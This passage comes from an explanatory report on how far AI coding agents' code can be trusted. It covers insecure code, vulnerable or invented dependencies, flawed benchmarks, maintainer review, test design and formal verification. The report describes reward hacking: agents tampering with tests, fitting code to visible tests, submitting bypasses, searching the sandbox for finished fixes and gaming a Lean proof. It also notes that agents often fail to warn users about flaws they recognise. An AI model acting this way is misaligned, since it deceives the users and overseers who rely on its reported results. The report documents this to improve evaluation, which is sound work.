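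The agents often recognised the flaws afterwards. Sun and colleagues asked three models whether their own vulnerable solutions contained bugs, and the models identified the right one in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain the code, they cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere 76.5% of the time. But three of the five models never warned the user about the flaw when they finished the task, and the other two did so in at most 11.8% of their vulnerable solutions. A project's owner should therefore ask for a review explicitly, and should repair known flaws before giving an agent new work.

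### Packages that agents choose

Code without flaws of its own can still import a vulnerable package. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow. The models worked without a harness and had to write a version number beside each package they imported. The researchers then looked up every version in OSV, a public vulnerability database.

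Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of answers used at least one package version with a known vulnerability. Most of these vulnerabilities were public before the model's training data ended. The models preferred versions that had been popular for some time, typically released 9 to 31 months before the end of the training data. They also often chose the same versions. For `requests`, a package that fetches web pages, 75% of the version numbers they gave were 2.31.0.

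The study probably overstates the models' share of the blame. Wang and colleagues included only packages with at least one known vulnerability in their history, and where a model gave no version they filled in the latest release. Django 6.0.1, the most common vulnerable version in their data, appeared 400 times, probably mostly because of this rule, since nearly all of the models had finished training before its release. When the researchers asked for a separate list of packages instead, GPT-5.4 gave a version for only 6% of them. Even so, 28% of its answers included a vulnerable version, compared with 46% when it wrote versions beside the imports. Always installing the latest release would therefore reduce the exposure but leave much of it.

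About 11% of package references matched no published release, usually because the model had made up a plausible version number. Several models specified version 4.8.0 of an image-processing package whose real releases have a fourth part, such as 4.8.0.74. An invented version only makes the installation fail, but an invented package name is more dangerous because an attacker can register it and wait for agents to install it. Wang and colleagues describe this risk, drawing on earlier research. Their own data includes 241 names that they couldn't match to a package, but some came from gaps in their lookup table.

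Many package versions that did exist didn't work either. The packages installed together and were compatible with the code in 63% of the best model's answers and 20% of the worst model's. Older packages often rely on a component that Python removed in version 3.12. In a separate set of tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2's choices met both conditions 91% of the time on Python 3.10 and 34% on 3.12.

Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions barely helped, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with the instruction. Giving them a list of safe versions from the database worked much better. The share of GPT-5.4's answers that included a vulnerable version fell from 46% to 11%, and the other models' shares fell to between 15% and 28%. The models seem not to know which versions have which vulnerabilities, so a program should look this up for them.

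Vaughan (2026), in a post also titled *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, describes how to do this in Codex. The harness runs a script before each command. If the command installs a package, the script checks the version with pip-audit, which looks it up in a vulnerability database, and blocks the installation if it finds an entry. The model can't override the script. However, the script printed in the post reads only the versions in the command itself, so it wouldn't check packages listed in a separate file.

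Vaughan's settings also limit downloads to two public catalogues, PyPI and npm. That doesn't stop an attacker who has registered an invented name in one of them, so a firm needs a list of approved packages. The script should refuse any name that isn't on the list until a person has looked at the package. It should then confirm that the version exists, look it up in the database and pin it. The firm has to repeat the lookup regularly, because researchers keep finding vulnerabilities in versions that had none on record at installation. A database also can't list a flaw that nobody has reported, so this check would probably have missed the backdoor in LiteLLM during its three hours online.

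### Reminders, scanners and reviewers

The simplest remedy for flaws in the code itself is to ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues reran four models with one extra sentence in the prompt, which asked for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". Zhao and colleagues tried a pair of more elaborate prompts on SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. One told the agent to first choose the likely types of weakness from a list, and the other named the right type.

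| Remedy | Model | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence reminder | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
| One-sentence reminder | GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
| One-sentence reminder | Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% |
| One-sentence reminder | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |
| Agent chooses likely weaknesses | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% → 50.0% | 11.8% → 14.5% |
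| Prompt names the weakness | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% → 55.4% | 11.8% → 15.1% |

The reminder nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate at almost no cost, so there is little reason to leave it out. Claude 4 Sonnet may have gained less because it is older, or because the SusVibes prompts already contained a general security reminder. Even with the reminder, more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions were broken or insecure, and results on tasks about private information barely improved. In Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tasks, reminders also reduced the copying of flaws but did not end it. Instructions to follow the project's style, which many developers routinely give, increased the copying.

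Scanners find some of the remaining flaws, but reviewing their alerts takes a lot of work. Chen and colleagues ran Semgrep, a static scanner, on the agents' code and checked 120 flagged programs by hand. About half were harmless, 39% were risky under certain conditions, and 11% were definitely vulnerable. At that rate, a reviewer would have to check about nine flagged programs to find one definite vulnerability. The study doesn't report how many flaws the scanner missed. A general scanner also has no information about which suppliers may see which payment slips, so it can't check those permissions.

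Using a second agent as a reviewer looks more promising, but none of these studies measured this directly. Wu and colleagues found that at least one of six models wrote working and secure code for 44% of tasks, compared with 25% for the best model alone. The 44% assumes picking the right model for each task with hindsight, whereas a reviewer has to find the flaw. Sun and colleagues' 69.9% is closer to what a reviewer does, although each model reviewed its own work. If a reviewer caught that share of the flaws in Claude Fable 5's working solutions, and the agent repaired them all correctly, the joint rate would rise from 25% to about 71%.

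The models would probably do worse in real reviews. Sun and colleagues' review tasks covered only memory flaws, which models handle best. The tasks also included only vulnerable solutions, so they didn't measure how often the models would report bugs in secure code. A reviewer that objected to everything would have scored 100% if its objections included the right bug.

### How close the benchmarks come to daily work

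All three vulnerability benchmarks are built from places where programmers had already made a mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured the hardest ones. So although 72% of Claude Fable 5's working solutions were insecure, that doesn't mean 72% of all the code it writes is. A script that renames files on one person's computer, for example, may offer an attacker no way in. But most of the security tests check only for the flaw that the programmer made, so a solution that passes them may contain others.

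The agents also worked alone and had one attempt. A professional developer might read the code and ask for changes, but the clerk would not. Task descriptions in the benchmarks are much longer than most people's requests, at about 200 words in SecureVibeBench and 250 lines for the smallest tasks in the Last Secure Code Benchmark. A shorter request leaves more decisions to the agent, which could make its code less secure than in the benchmarks.

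Benchmarks also differ from a firm's private software because they use code that agents may remember. Wu and colleagues read failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced well-known open-source code from memory, including its flaw. An agent can't do that with private software, so the benchmarks may overstate this kind of failure. But the agent may copy any flaws already in the private software.

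The clerk's payment script is simpler than any of these tasks, and its security tests can be simple too. Besides the invoice whose file name contains a command, a tester could send the script a supplier name thousands of characters long and an invoice whose fields contain the symbols that separate payments in the bank's file. After each run, the tester would check that no extra program had started and that the payment file contained only approved payments.

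## When code passes its tests: SWE-bench Verified and the maintainers' review

The clerk's payment script also has to pay the right amounts, and functional tests are the usual evidence that it does. Most research on how far to trust such tests has used SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks whose scores AI companies routinely quoted when releasing a model.

### How a project's own tests grade a patch

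SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature. A programmer later resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers accept or reject. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. A grading program then runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. The fix tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is resolved. The regression tests pass both before and after the fix, so they show whether the patch broke something else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

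Suppose the clerk's script ignored credit notes. A fix test might give it an invoice for €100 and a credit note for €20 and check that the payment is €80. The regression tests would check that ordinary invoices still add up. A patch that subtracted every credit note from the payment to the first supplier on the list could pass all these tests.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, when the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI judged 59.4% of these tasks flawed.

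In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features missing from the description. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three bugs.

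The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were the hardest for a strong model. But the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated the share at 5% to 10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

Models had also seen some of the answers in training, because the projects are public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Since flawed tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, a two-point gain could come from better programming or from more recent training data. Neither finding shows whether a patch that passes the tests is good enough for a project to use.

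### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026 Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on a review by four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers judged 296 patches by five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet from mid-2024 and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025. They worked in GitHub as they normally would and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

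The main analysis covers patches that had passed the automated tests. METR counted every other patch as rejected. To check this assumption, it showed the maintainers 31 failed patches from 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch for only one task.

Reviewers disagree with each other, so even good patches sometimes get rejected. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, so METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, the corrected rate is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%, meaning they accepted the agent's patches half as often as the human-written ones. The automated score needs no correction because every human patch passes the tests.

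The agents' merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their automated scores after the correction, and 34.9 points below without it. Together, these gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all attempts, or 33% after the correction.

The correction is uncertain, partly because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could be between about 54% and 80%, so a raw 34% could correspond to a corrected rate between 43% and 63%. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches, since these were already part of their projects. In that case the 68% is too high, and the corrected figures understate how often maintainers would accept the agents' patches.

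The maintainers chose among three reasons for a rejection.

- Code quality: the patch works but is long-winded or ignores the project's conventions.
- Breaks other code: the patch resolves the issue and damages something unrelated.
- Core functionality: the patch doesn't resolve the issue, although it passed the tests written for it.

The mix of failures changed with newer models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches with broken core functionality. With Claude 4 Opus, the main change was that fewer patches failed the tests and more passed with poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote better-quality code. GPT-5's code quality was worse than that of Anthropic's models. Poor style would matter little in the clerk's script, but a core functionality failure would send out wrong payments.

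The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so a single strict maintainer could account for much of the difference. The direction of the result is more certain, because the gap appeared in all three projects and persisted when METR counted a patch as a success if the reviewer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

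METR's most important caveat is that the agents had one attempt and no feedback. Human contributors usually get comments and revise their work, and an agent could too. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write mergeable patches, and it expects better prompts to fix many of the quality problems. The reviewers also lacked the automatic checks that projects normally run on each change. In the agents' favour, METR told reviewers to ignore missing tests, which a maintainer might normally require.

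### FrontierCode and newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's study with models from 2026. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for it, spending over 40 hours on each. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how they turned their own standards into criteria. Some criteria are ordinary tests, while others limit which files a patch may touch or have a language model judge readability. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion that the maintainer would require for merging.

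In one task, the agent must add a function that prints warnings and use it throughout the program. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is currently the same as if every line used the function, so no test of that output could detect the problem. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place.

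In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Kimi K3 17.7%. A solution that meets the hard criteria but misses softer ones earns only partial credit, so these scores aren't merge rates. The tasks are also larger than METR's, where the human fix changed about 17 lines on average, so newer agents would probably do better with METR's reviewers than these scores suggest. Cognition doesn't publish the tasks, which keeps them out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking them as engineers checked OpenAI's.

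### OpenAI's second audit

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a later audit, which it reports in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. Agents built on Codex made several independent passes, in which they explored each project, ran its tests and studied why models had failed. A researcher then made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark),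 and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was roughly 30%.

Most of the faults resembled those in the earlier audit, but some tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the filter worked partly from records of failure, and a test that accepts bad work produces what looks like a success. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

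A common way to grade a fix for a security bug is to check whether the input that used to crash the program still does, but this check can miss faults in the fix. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that researchers at Northwestern University also ran the tests that maintainers had written for 112 real fixes. The newest of three Claude models stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time. One patch for a bug in the programming language PHP stopped the crash by raising an error whenever the input looked unusual, so it also rejected input that PHP should accept.

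### Ways to strengthen tests

Agents often write the tests for their own code, and many of these tests check very little. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik (2026) analysed 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained weak explicit checks or none. A test with no explicit checks passes unless the program crashes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' merged fixes for slow code. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the code before the fix, so they gave no evidence that the fix worked.

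Better-targeted tests help less than one might expect. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) looked at the first test that a Qwen model's patch passed in each of 893 runs. In about half of the runs, the model had run the test file or module where the benchmark later added its hidden tests. In those runs, 28% of the patches still failed the hidden tests.

There are three established ways to make tests harder to pass by accident. The table shows each one applied to `total`, a function that adds up the approved invoices in a batch.

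| Method | Example | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | `assert total([approved(100), rejected(50)]) == 100`, in a file the agent can't open | Code that works only on the examples the agent saw |
| Generated inputs checked against a property | For 1,000 random batches, `assert total(batch + [rejected(50)]) == total(batch)` | Combinations that nobody thought to try |
| Deliberately broken code | Delete the approval check from `total` and expect at least one test to fail | Tests that don't check approval |

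Hidden tests work best when the expected answers come from an independent source instead of being made up by the tester. In Epoch AI and METR's MirrorCode benchmark, agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, and their versions must match the original's output on hidden tests, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The same approach works outside benchmarks, although a new version that matches the old program also reproduces its mistakes. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a team that used agents to rewrite STAR, a program that locates fragments of genetic code in a genome. The team ran the old and new versions on 10,000 fragments from yeast cells. On single-ended fragments they agreed 99.815% of the time, which leaves about 18 disagreements per 10,000 for someone to explain.

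Testing with generated inputs doesn't require a reference program, only a rule that must always hold. In the table, the rule is that adding a rejected invoice never changes the total. A tester can state this rule without knowing the right total for any batch. The rule doesn't check whether approved invoices add up correctly, so a function that always returned zero would satisfy it. *Merged, Not Measured* used a related technique that generates tests for the lines a fix has changed. In 14 of 30 merged fixes, these tests found changes in behaviour that the fix's description didn't mention.

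Mutation testing checks a program's tests by breaking the code on purpose. *SWE Atlas* (2026) uses it to grade agents on the tests they write. The tests must all pass on the working project, then fail when the relevant code is replaced with a stand-in that does nothing. FrontierCode similarly rejects tests that pass on the original unfixed code. Replacing a whole function is a crude change, though. A test that fails when `total` is empty could still pass when only the approval check is missing, so the small deletion in the table is harder for tests to catch.

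None of these methods covers every possible input, which only a proof can do.

### Agents that satisfy the test without doing the task

A passing test can also be poor evidence because the agent wrote its code to pass the test rather than to solve the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, after the reward that a model receives in training when its code passes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes several forms of it and the traces they leave. An agent may edit the tests or their expected results, which shows up in the list of changed files. It may also fit its code to the visible tests, for example by returning €80 whenever it sees the file name of the test invoice. A reviewer can find this by looking for code that mentions names or values from the tests.

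*SWE-Marathon* (2026) gives the clearest count. It has 20 large tasks, such as writing a compiler or rebuilding a payments service, that would each take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. Thirteen combinations of model and harness attempted each task five times, for 1,300 runs. A language model read the full log of every run and scored it from 0 (honest engineering) to 1. A score above 0.3 meant the agent had taken at least one suspicious step, such as probing the grading program, and a score above 0.85 meant the work it handed in contained a deliberate bypass.

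Agents took a suspicious step in 13.8% of the runs and submitted a bypass in 10.2%. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The benchmark's defences rejected all 132 bypasses that the judge identified. But a shortcut that left no trace in the log would appear as an honest success, so the paper treats its rates as lower bounds.

Models seem more likely to look for an existing fix when a task is hard. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard tasks from Linux and two other large projects. The sandbox had no internet access, and Gui had removed every later version of the code from it. Gui read the logs and found that nearly every model still searched for the finished fix, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. They looked first in the project's version history, then in its internal storage, and finally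 across the rest of the machine. Gui's most serious class includes some actions that are also ordinary debugging, such as listing the installed software, so the counts may include innocent steps.

Whether looking up an answer is cheating depends on what the test is for. When the Northwestern researchers left one agent access to a project's history, it found an earlier related fix and copied it almost line for line. They considered this reasonable, since a human developer would do the same. It helps a firm that wants a bug fixed, but it misleads a buyer who uses the benchmark score to judge how the agent handles new problems, because the buyer's private software has no finished fix to copy. Tampering with tests is unjustified in both cases.

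Besides deleting version histories, as Wu and colleagues did for the Last Secure Code Benchmark, testers can cut off the network and keep the grading files on another machine. Where agents need the internet, testers can inspect the logs. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, Cognition allows legitimate browsing but gives a zero to any run in which the agent consulted a source containing the solution. A firm that uses agents on its own code can more simply restore its own copy of the tests before running them and read any change to a test file before the rest of the patch.

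### Changes that no second person reads

METR's maintainers read the patches, a step that many projects skip. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), which tracks agents' public output, examined 230 agent-written changes that established GitHub projects merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026. In 44.3% of cases, no person other than the author had reviewed the change on GitHub. Human review varied widely by agent, covering 87.5% of Cursor's merged changes and 33.3% of Claude Code's.

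These figures count a change as having no reviewer even if the developer who asked an agent for it read it carefully before merging. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on a study of 25,264 agent-written pull requests from mid-2025, in which the same developer reviewed, corrected and merged the code in 78.9% of cases. Projects merged 81.2% of the requests that one person handled and 80.3% of those that several people handled, so an extra reader rarely changed the decision. The study didn't follow the code after the merge, when missed faults would appear.

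Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked every line that people and agents added to 182 projects over about a year, and recorded when and why later changes altered or removed those lines. Agents' code needed about as much later work overall as people's, but 46% more corrective work, such as bug fixes. Each additional 10 percentage points of changes merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance of agents' code. At that rate, a project that skips review half the time would have about 26% more maintenance than one that skips it a tenth of the time. These projects may differ in other ways too, so the result doesn't show that review alone would reduce maintenance.

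Projects skip review partly because agents have made it the slow step. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises a Harvard study of more than 700 companies, in which the time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49% after agents arrived, and the share of changes that reviewers sent back nearly doubled. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, in which about a quarter of maintainers had no check in place for AI-assisted code.

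The invoice firm has no one to review the clerk's script, but it has a reference that most benchmarks lack, a year of invoices and the payments people made for them. The clerk can run the script on each past month and compare its payment file with the real one, line by line. The agent should not see any of those months while it writes the script. The clerk should look up the reason for every difference, because the error may be in the old payment.

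## Proving agent-written code correct

Replaying a year of invoices tests the clerk's script only on those invoices, and a later one may be unlike any of them. Formal verification covers every allowed input. It used to be slow work for specialists, but agents can now write many of the proofs for little more than a dollar each.

### How a proof covers every input

A specification usually has two parts. The precondition defines which inputs are allowed, and the postcondition defines which outputs are correct for them. For a function that adds up a batch of invoices, the precondition might be that no amount is negative, and the postcondition might be that the result equals the sum of the amounts. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) defines the resulting guarantee to be that, for every input the specification allows, the program produces an output the specification accepts.

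Ten amounts of up to €1,000 each, counted in cents, can form about 10^50 different batches, so nobody can test them all. A proof can cover every batch by using an invariant, a fact that stays true each time the program repeats its loop. For a program that adds up a batch, the invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the amounts read so far. This is true at the start, when both are zero. If it is true after some number of amounts, adding the next one keeps it true. It is therefore true after the last amount, however long the batch is.

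Dafny is a programming language with specifications built in, and Verus adds them to Rust, a language popular for software that must be fast and secure. Both turn the program and its specification into logical formulas for an automatic solver. If the solver can't finish the proof, the programmer or agent adds hints, such as the invariant. In Lean, the programmer or agent has to supply the whole proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. An agent can therefore guess freely at proofs, because the kernel should reject any that contain a faulty step.

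### Vero

In *Vero* (August 2026), Ye, Lou and colleagues tested whether agents can write and verify whole software projects. They translated code from 43 projects into Lean. Thirty of these are Python libraries, and the other 13 already had formal specifications in another language. The projects range from calendar functions to blockchain contracts. Across all of them, the agent has to write 743 functions and prove 2,705 specifications. In a sample task about bank accounts, one specification requires every new account to have a balance of zero.

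In the main version of the test, the agent writes both the functions and the proofs. In the other version, it receives working functions and writes only the proofs. In both versions, a project counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification, since the code could still have a bug if any were left unproved.

The grader copies the agent's work into a fresh copy of the project, which undoes any attempt to weaken a specification. It then lists the axioms (statements assumed without proof) behind each proof and allows only Lean's three standard ones. Fixed rules and a language model look for subtler tricks. While Ye and colleagues were building the benchmark, one agent had to write a function that finds the shortest path through a network. For the proofs, it defined the function as whatever answer satisfied the specification, then attached an ordinary algorithm for the computer to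 run. The program matched the reference on 20,440 generated networks, so testing would not have exposed the trick. The grader now rejects the Lean feature that made it possible.

Each agent had 90 minutes per project.

| Agent | Solved, code and proofs | Solved, proofs only | Cost, code and proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, extra-high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 | $2,865 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 8 | 10 | $1,983 |
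| GPT-5.5 in Codex, default effort | 2 | 6 | $928 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 2 | 2 | $633 |

The two Claude models were still writing proofs when time ran out, so a longer limit would probably narrow the gap. No agent finished ten of the projects in either version.

The best agent proved 87% of all specifications but completed only 63% of the projects. In one project, which has a contract that works like a piggy bank, every agent proved the same 17 of the 23 specifications, all of which concern a single action, such as a stranger trying to smash the bank. Every agent failed the other six, which concern every state the contract could reach through any series of actions. For the invoice firm, proving that one batch adds up is like the first kind of specification, and proving that no invoice is ever paid twice is like the second.

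### Newer results on real code

Most software isn't written in Lean, so two October studies used Aeneas to translate Rust programs into Lean. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started from 1,007 programming-contest problems with Rust solutions and specifications reviewed by experts. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. When VeriContest appeared in May, the best model produced an accepted proof for only 14% of the problems. Better models explain only part of the rise, because the earlier model had one attempt and worked in Verus, whereas Opus 5.5 could keep checking its work in Lean.

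*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof-search system built around Claude Fable 5. The system proved or disproved 597 of 600 statements in an industrial benchmark and all 189 in Verina, a set of small programming tasks. The researchers then created a harder set, Aegis, by having models write Rust programs and statements about them. Given 30 minutes for each statement, the system proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled from Aegis.

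The two studies used the same translator and similar puzzles, yet Serbanuta and colleagues proved everything and Aegis proved about half. Time is probably not the main reason, since nine in ten of the proofs by Serbanuta and colleagues took under nine minutes. A likelier reason is that every contest problem came with a proof that its solution was correct, whereas nobody knew in advance whether the Aegis statements were true. Some of the unproved statements may be false, although Aegis also tries to disprove statements and no successful disproofs were reported for this sample.

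Vero's agents used older models, so their scores probably understate what agents can do now. But the proofs in both October studies were about small, self-contained programs, which are easier to verify than a whole project.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

A proof is only as useful as its specification. Suppose the clerk wants payments sorted by amount, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. In Dafny, this program meets it:

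```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The line that starts with `ensures` is the postcondition: no item may be larger than one that comes after it. The program always returns an empty list, which has no items to be out of order. The missing clause is that the output must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times:

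```dafny
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
```

The table shows why it has to count repeats, using the input 3, 1, 3.

| Output | In order | Same items, same number of times |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Yes | No |
| 0, 0, 0 | Yes | No |
| 1, 3 | Yes | No |
| 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes |

With both clauses, each input has exactly one acceptable output. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls such a specification strong, and calls it weak if it allows at least two outputs for some input. The paper's tool looks for weak specifications with mutation testing. It alters the program, keeps each altered version that still meets the specification, and runs it beside the original on generated inputs. If the outputs differ, the specification is weak, and anyone can confirm this by rerunning both programs on the same input.

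In one part of a benchmark called VeriEquivBench, 70% of the specifications labelled strong turned out to be weak. One specification, for a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder, required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned zero passed.

A weak specification, meaning one that allows more than one answer, isn't always a mistake. When payments are sorted by amount, for example, two equal payments can go in either order. A strong specification can still be wrong, because it may require the wrong answer.

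Experts make these mistakes too. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a verified system for running services across several computers. Its specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Other researchers disabled the code that filtered out repeated requests, and the proof still passed. A payment system with that change could pay a supplier twice.

A proof is also meaningless if no input can satisfy the precondition, because any program then meets the specification. *KaPilot* (2026), a system for Rust, detects this by adding a postcondition that is always false and running the verifier again. The second run should fail, and if it succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other.

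### How often verified code proves little

In November, *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured three ways verification can fall short. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 in two systems that write Dafny and convert it into ordinary code. One reproduced an earlier research system that produces Python, and the other was their own system, which produced Rust in this study.

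| What went wrong | Measured on | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny rejected the proof | Three sets of Python tasks | 0.9%, 2.8% and 7.8% of programs |
| Dafny accepted it, but no postcondition referred to the separate specification | The accepted Python programs | 98.1%, 97.3% and 97.7% |
| The postcondition referred to the specification, but the program failed hidden tests | Fully verified programs for two sets of Rust tasks | 11.5% and 14.8% |

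The second row shows that between 89% and 95% of the accepted Python programs had no postcondition. This is less serious than it looks, because the example in the system's instructions had none either and the model followed it. Vempaty and colleagues also point out that a postcondition can be meaningful without naming the separate specification. The failures in the third row may be partly due to faults in the conversion to Rust or in the tests. Even so, the figures show that the share of programs a verifier accepts is a poor measure of correctness.

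A reviewer can check for these problems without following the proof:

- Look for a postcondition. Without one, the proof mostly shows that the program finishes and avoids errors such as reading past the end of a list.
- Check that the postcondition uses the agreed specification. A simple program can do this in under ten milliseconds, but it will also accept a specification that is always true.
- Run the specification itself on right and wrong answers. For a program that finds the largest number in 5, 3, 7, it should accept 7 and reject 0. One of the paper's examples accepts any number that isn't negative.

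The last check is the most revealing. Of 1,316 Rust programs that passed both the proof check and the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also passed a set of checks that included it. Most of the specifications were faulty, even though the programs gave the right answers.

### Turning a request into a specification

Before code can be proved correct, somebody has to translate the user's one- or two-sentence description of the job into logic. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, considers this step the main obstacle to reliable AI-written code. For example, a program asked to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could keep one 2 or delete both, and a proof can't determine which the user meant.

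Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and shows the user one of those inputs with a proposed output to approve or reject. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share who judged AI-written code correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems. Still, the method would suit the clerk, who can't read Dafny but can say whether two invoices with the same number should both be paid.

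Agarwal and colleagues tested agents working alone on 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces. Each agent wrote a Verus specification for each problem, which the researchers ran on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong answers. Many of these test cases came from competitors who had tried to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every case for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored 22% to 26%.

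GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% if the tests had included only valid inputs and right answers, so specifications also need to be tested against wrong answers. Asking a model to review the specification is a weaker check, as GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of 191 faulty specifications that it had written.

Writing a precise specification for a program can be harder for a model than writing the program. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification, it wrote a correct program for 153. On VeriContest, the newer GPT-5.5 wrote 92% of the programs correctly on the first attempt but only 48% of the specifications. Newer models have probably become better at writing specifications, but the October proof results aren't evidence of this, because Serbanuta and colleagues gave their agents the specifications.

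These papers use the word "sound" differently. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it rejects everything incorrect, whereas Lahiri calls it sound if it accepts everything correct.

### What stays outside the proof

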